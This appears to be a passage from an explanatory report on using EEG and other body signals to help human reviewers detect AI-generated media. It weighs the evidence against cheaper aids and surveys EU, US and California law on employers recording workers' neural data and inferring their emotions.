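*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that treats attention as spread around the point of gaze. The model predicted preferences more accurately than a baseline.

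### When the AI disagrees with the reviewer

An EEG experiment on trust shows how easily a system could confuse disagreement with error. Thirty-four people judged 560 faces as real or AI-made. After each answer, they saw a verdict they believed came from an AI partner. A program actually generated the verdicts, agreeing with them on 75% of trials and disagreeing on the rest, regardless of whether the face was real. Participants were correct about 50% of the time.

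When the partner disagreed, the voltage near the back of the head was 1.3 microvolts more negative about 0.3 seconds after its verdict, and 3.1 microvolts more positive after about 0.7 seconds. The later difference is roughly five times as large as those between photographs and synthetic faces in the Milan experiment, so it might be easier to detect on a single trial.

But it would not reveal whether the AI was wrong. Participants were right only half the time, so the partner was right about half the time whether it agreed or disagreed with them. An interface that treated the response as a sign of AI error would have flagged correct and incorrect verdicts about equally often. Disagreement would be more informative if the reviewer were usually right, but the system could detect it without EEG by comparing the two answers.

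The voltage of participants' brain activity was also 1.6 microvolts higher when they were about to call a face fake than when they were about to call it real. The researchers did not compare responses to faces that were actually real and fake, so this experiment doesn't show any implicit detection.

After every 28 faces, participants rated how reliable the partner was. Changes in these ratings were related to EEG activity from about a fifth of a second before the participant's own answer, and so before the partner gave its verdict. The researchers suggest that people based their trust in the AI partly on confidence in their own judgments, but they could not test this directly because they did not ask participants how confident they were. If they are right, a signal that seems to measure trust in an AI may reflect the reviewer's self-confidence more than their trust.

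### Cheaper aids

Confidence ratings take only a moment to collect, and in Baker's experiment they worked better than EEG. But with Ivory's voice clones, listeners' confidence predicted whether they were right slightly worse than chance. An employer could find out whether confidence is useful by mixing items with known answers into reviewers' work and checking whether reviewers are right more often when they feel sure.

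Asking more people can help even if their votes aren't weighted. In Baker's simulated groups of 16, a simple majority was right on 94 to 99% of all trials, including those in dim light. Majority voting also worked very well among Russell's experienced readers of AI text.

Pooling judgements by majority vote reduces accuracy when most people make the same mistake. Kramer's viewers correctly labelled only 20% of synthetic faces. If nine such viewers voted and their errors were independent, the majority would catch about 2%. Reviewers would need feedback or better instructions before pooling could help.

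Automated detectors work without measuring anyone's reactions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. If 100 of 1,000 items were fake, it would flag 90 fakes and 45 genuine items. Two-thirds of the flagged items would be fake, compared with 10.8% for the brain signal. But real detectors may do much worse on fakes from new generators, and people outperformed a detector on videos in Pehlivanoglu's experiment. Combining people with software may therefore work better than either alone.

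Software can also look for factual errors in AI-written text. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that compare a model's claims with retrieved documents, or ask the model the same question several times and flag answers that change. These methods can fail if the documents are wrong or the model repeats its mistake. But they can flag errors that look plausible to the reader, which the EEG failed to detect.

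Some cameras, editing programs and AI generators attach a digitally signed provenance record of how they made or changed an image. If the signature is valid and the signer is trustworthy, this record is much stronger evidence of origin than a viewer's reaction. A missing record proves little, because taking a screenshot usually removes it and many genuine files never had one. A valid record also does not show that the content is true. A log of the system's actions and the source of each claim would be more useful to a reviewer of AI outputs.

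EEG also takes time to set up. In Zhu's experiment, preparing the equipment and explaining the task took 30 minutes of each 90-minute session. Participants judged 120 image descriptions in the remaining hour, so at that pace they could have judged another 60 in those 30 minutes.

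## May an employer record a reviewer's brain or body signals?

The answer depends on where the reviewer works and what the device infers. From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit employers from using AI tools to collect employees' brain data. Most other US states have no specific rule about brain data. In the EU, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions. A device that only flags suspicious items might not be covered by the EU ban, but it would still have to comply with data protection law.

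### What EU law asks of human oversight

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's version updated to July 2026, requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, policing or credit scoring. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

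Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure the overseer, and it creates no exception to the Act's bans. This holds even though an employer might argue that EEG would help to reveal automation bias, for example by showing that a reviewer had stopped paying attention. The company that supplies the system is responsible for making overseers aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. As an added safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

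### Is "this looks fake" an emotion?

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Pingen (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed official interpretation of the ban, but they do not bind the courts.

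The guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, but their definition of such data includes EEG, heartbeat and eye tracking. Their definition of the workplace includes online work and contractors, so a company could not avoid the ban by outsourcing its content moderation.

Deciding that an image looks fake is a judgment about the image, and is not among the emotions the guidelines list, which include anger, surprise and satisfaction. In one of their examples, a university may use eye-tracking software in an online exam to check whether students are looking at forbidden material, because the software does not infer their emotions. By the same reasoning, a device that reports only that an item should be checked again would probably be outside the ban.

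That argument is weaker if the device works by detecting the reviewer's emotional reaction. The list of emotions is not exhaustive, and the Commission wants the ban read broadly enough to cover intentions too. Skin conductance and pupil size partly reflect arousal, and the exam software would become unlawful if it also detected "emotional arousal". A system that predicted a reviewer's answer from EEG recorded just before the key press might be inferring an intention. However, the ban mentions only emotions, so a court might not extend it to intentions.

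| What the device reports | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| "Check this item again" | Probably outside the ban |
| The reviewer is surprised or suspicious | Surprise is a listed emotion, and suspicion may well count too |
| The reviewer is satisfied with an AI's answer | Satisfaction is a listed emotion |
| The reviewer is about to answer "real" | Possibly an intention |
| The reviewer is bored or inattentive | Banned, unless inattention would pose a specific danger, as with dangerous machinery |
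| The reviewer is tired | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |

An employer is allowed to use a device to detect a reviewer's fatigue, but usually not to detect boredom. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since bored and drowsy reviewers could both respond slowly and weakly to what is on the screen.

A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ban can also cover a device on sale if it is merely capable of inferring emotions. Some commercial EEG software, such as that used in Arisoy and colleagues' deepfake video experiment, already scores engagement and distraction. A vendor might have to remove these scores before selling the equipment to employers for spotting fakes.

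The exceptions would rarely help. The guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health and exclude protecting property against theft or fraud, so a bank could not use the safety exception to catch cloned voices. The medical exception covers treatment with certified medical devices but not general monitoring of stress, so an employer could not use AI to monitor brain signals for burnout, even to protect content moderators who watch violent material all day. A system that did qualify for an exception would still count as high-risk, so a person would have to oversee it.

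### Consent under European data protection law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the Act does not ban may still be unlawful under other rules. The most important here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires employers to have a legal basis for recording information about identifiable workers, and a further justification for especially sensitive data, such as health data and biometric data used to identify someone.

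EEG recordings might not count as sensitive biometric data if a device used them only to flag images. The GDPR's definition of biometric data covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, which the European Commission notes is narrower than the AI Act's definition. But the recordings would become health data if an employer examined them for signs of depression or epilepsy. They might count as health data even if no one looked for those signs, because they could still contain them.

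Consent is a weak justification when an employer asks for it. Under the GDPR, people must be free to refuse consent and to withdraw it without penalty. European data protection authorities doubt that most employees can refuse freely, because they may fear for their jobs or promotions. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless state that employers who use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons need consent under data protection law, so an employer could need consent that the authorities would hesitate to accept as genuine. These employers must also consult workers or their representatives.

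Other legal grounds are also hard to use because the evidence for the signals is weak. An employer who relied on a legitimate business interest would have to show that the recording was necessary and that no less intrusive method would work as well. That would be difficult because the signal is right about 52% of the time and the employer could instead ask for a confidence rating or a second opinion.

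People who label AI outputs through online platforms may have stronger protection. An EU directive on platform work prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, and it applies from December 2026. A "psychological state" could include attention or suspicion even if neither counts as an emotion.

### State, federal and international rules

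In February 2026, four US states had laws on neural data: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut (Cooley, 2026). Colorado acted first, in April 2024. Its law requires companies to get consent before collecting neural data, but does not cover employees (Morrison Foerster, 2024). It also covers only data that a company uses or intends to use for identification, according to the law firm Hunton. The law would therefore not apply, on both grounds, to an employer who recorded EEG only to find fakes. A separate Colorado law on biometric data does protect employees, according to TrueVault, but it is unclear whether that law would cover EEG used to check images.

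California's privacy law has covered neural data since January 2025, and it protects employees. It defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information" (Baker McKenzie, 2024). But the law does not require consent before collection and gives people only a limited right to opt out of some uses.

Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is much stricter. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or to recognise or predict anyone's emotional state. Employers in California therefore may not use AI tools to collect EEG data, whether or not "this looks fake" counts as an emotion. The law contains no exception for employees who agree. Employers face penalties of up to $500 per violation, and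 people who sue them can also seek punitive damages.

Eye tracking is harder to classify because the California law does not specify whether gaze or pupil size counts as neural data. An Illinois bill that Cooley describes treats pupil dilation as nonneural, and a California court might do the same. If it did, an eye tracker that only flagged items would be lawful, but one that inferred frustration would not.

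Readers of the California law also disagree about its safety clause, which permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they fall outside the ban. Before the bill passed, LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* described it as allowing employers to collect brain data for safety. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) interpret the clause as allowing safety tools only if they do not collect neural data or infer emotions with AI. A California Assembly committee interpreted a similar clause in an earlier version of the bill the same way. Under either interpretation, the clause would rarely cover checking for synthetic media.

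On the same day, Newsom signed another law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer could not, for example, dismiss a moderator only because software had scored their attention as low.

The US has no comparable federal law. Three Democratic senators introduced the *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* in September 2025, and the bill tracker PolicySoup lists it as still in committee. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study the gaps in existing law within a year, but it would not restrict employers. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can already pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only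 case by case.

Older federal employment laws may offer more protection. Under disability law, employers can require current staff to have a medical examination only if it is job-related and necessary for the business, and recording brain activity could count as a medical examination. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff. It could apply if an employer used the sensors to find out whether a reviewer had knowingly let a fake through.

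In 2025, UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which LAist describes as the first global standard for neural data. The Recommendation warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. But it is addressed to governments and isn't binding, so a reviewer could not enforce it against an employer.

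### What else the recordings could reveal

Employers who use brain sensors often look for fatigue or loss of focus. LAist describes headbands that monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners. It also reports that a Chinese power company has removed staff from critical posts after warnings from sensors in their hats. Brain data can also contain signs of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, which an employer might use to discriminate.

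Recordings of a reviewer could reveal more than recordings of a driver, because the employer knows exactly what the reviewer was looking at. In experiments described above, EEG varied with how attractive a face was and with whether a headline matched the reader's politics. A moderator sees many faces and political posts, so their responses might hint at their sexual orientation or political opinions. The AI Act separately bans systems that categorise people by inferring either from biometric data.

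Long-term recording would make such inferences easier. Suppose a moderator's average responses to two kinds of political post differ by a tenth of the standard deviation of a single reading. That difference is far too small to interpret the response to one post. But after 5,000 posts of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be √(2/5,000), or 0.02 standard deviations. The difference would be five times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the person responds differently to the two kinds. Real recordings drift, so the result would be less clear. Even so, an employer might learn a good deal about the reviewer while learning very little about whether any particular item was fake.

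Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, told CalMatters that brain data currently reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate do. But she thinks this may change as the sensors and the AI that interprets their data improve.

### Voluntary use on the reviewer's own device

Giving reviewers control of the recordings would reduce many of these privacy problems. Emotiv, which makes EEG earbuds, told CalMatters that it opposes "covert or coercive workplace surveillance" and that people should control how others use their brain data. A voluntary system could process the EEG on the reviewer's own device, privately suggest a second look at an item and then delete the recording. The employer would see only the reviewer's final decision, so it could not search the recordings for signs of illness or political views.

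In one example from the European guidelines, call-centre staff may use emotion recognition for their own training if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect assessments or promotions. A prompt shown only to the reviewer could have the same safeguards, so the guidelines may allow it. In California, an employer who supplied the device might still break the new law, because it bans collecting neural data and has no exception for data the employer never sees. The legal risk would probably be lower if reviewers chose and bought their own devices, since the law restricts only employers.

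Critics doubt that such use would remain voluntary. Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University, expects employers to begin by monitoring fatigue and later use brain data in management decisions. Reviewers who declined a headset might also seem less careful than colleagues who accepted one. Farahany fears that workers will avoid even thinking about subjects that could upset their employer, such as forming a union. According to LAist, a 2024 study by the Neurorights Foundation found that two-thirds of the neurotechnology companies surveyed allowed themselves to share data with third parties.

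Even if recordings never left the device, the employer could test whether the prompts were useful by mixing items with known answers into the work and comparing reviewers' error rates with the prompts on and off. Some reviewers should receive prompts at random times, because any prompt might make people look more carefully. If the prompts based on EEG reduced errors no more than the random ones, the employer would have no reason to record reviewers' brain signals.
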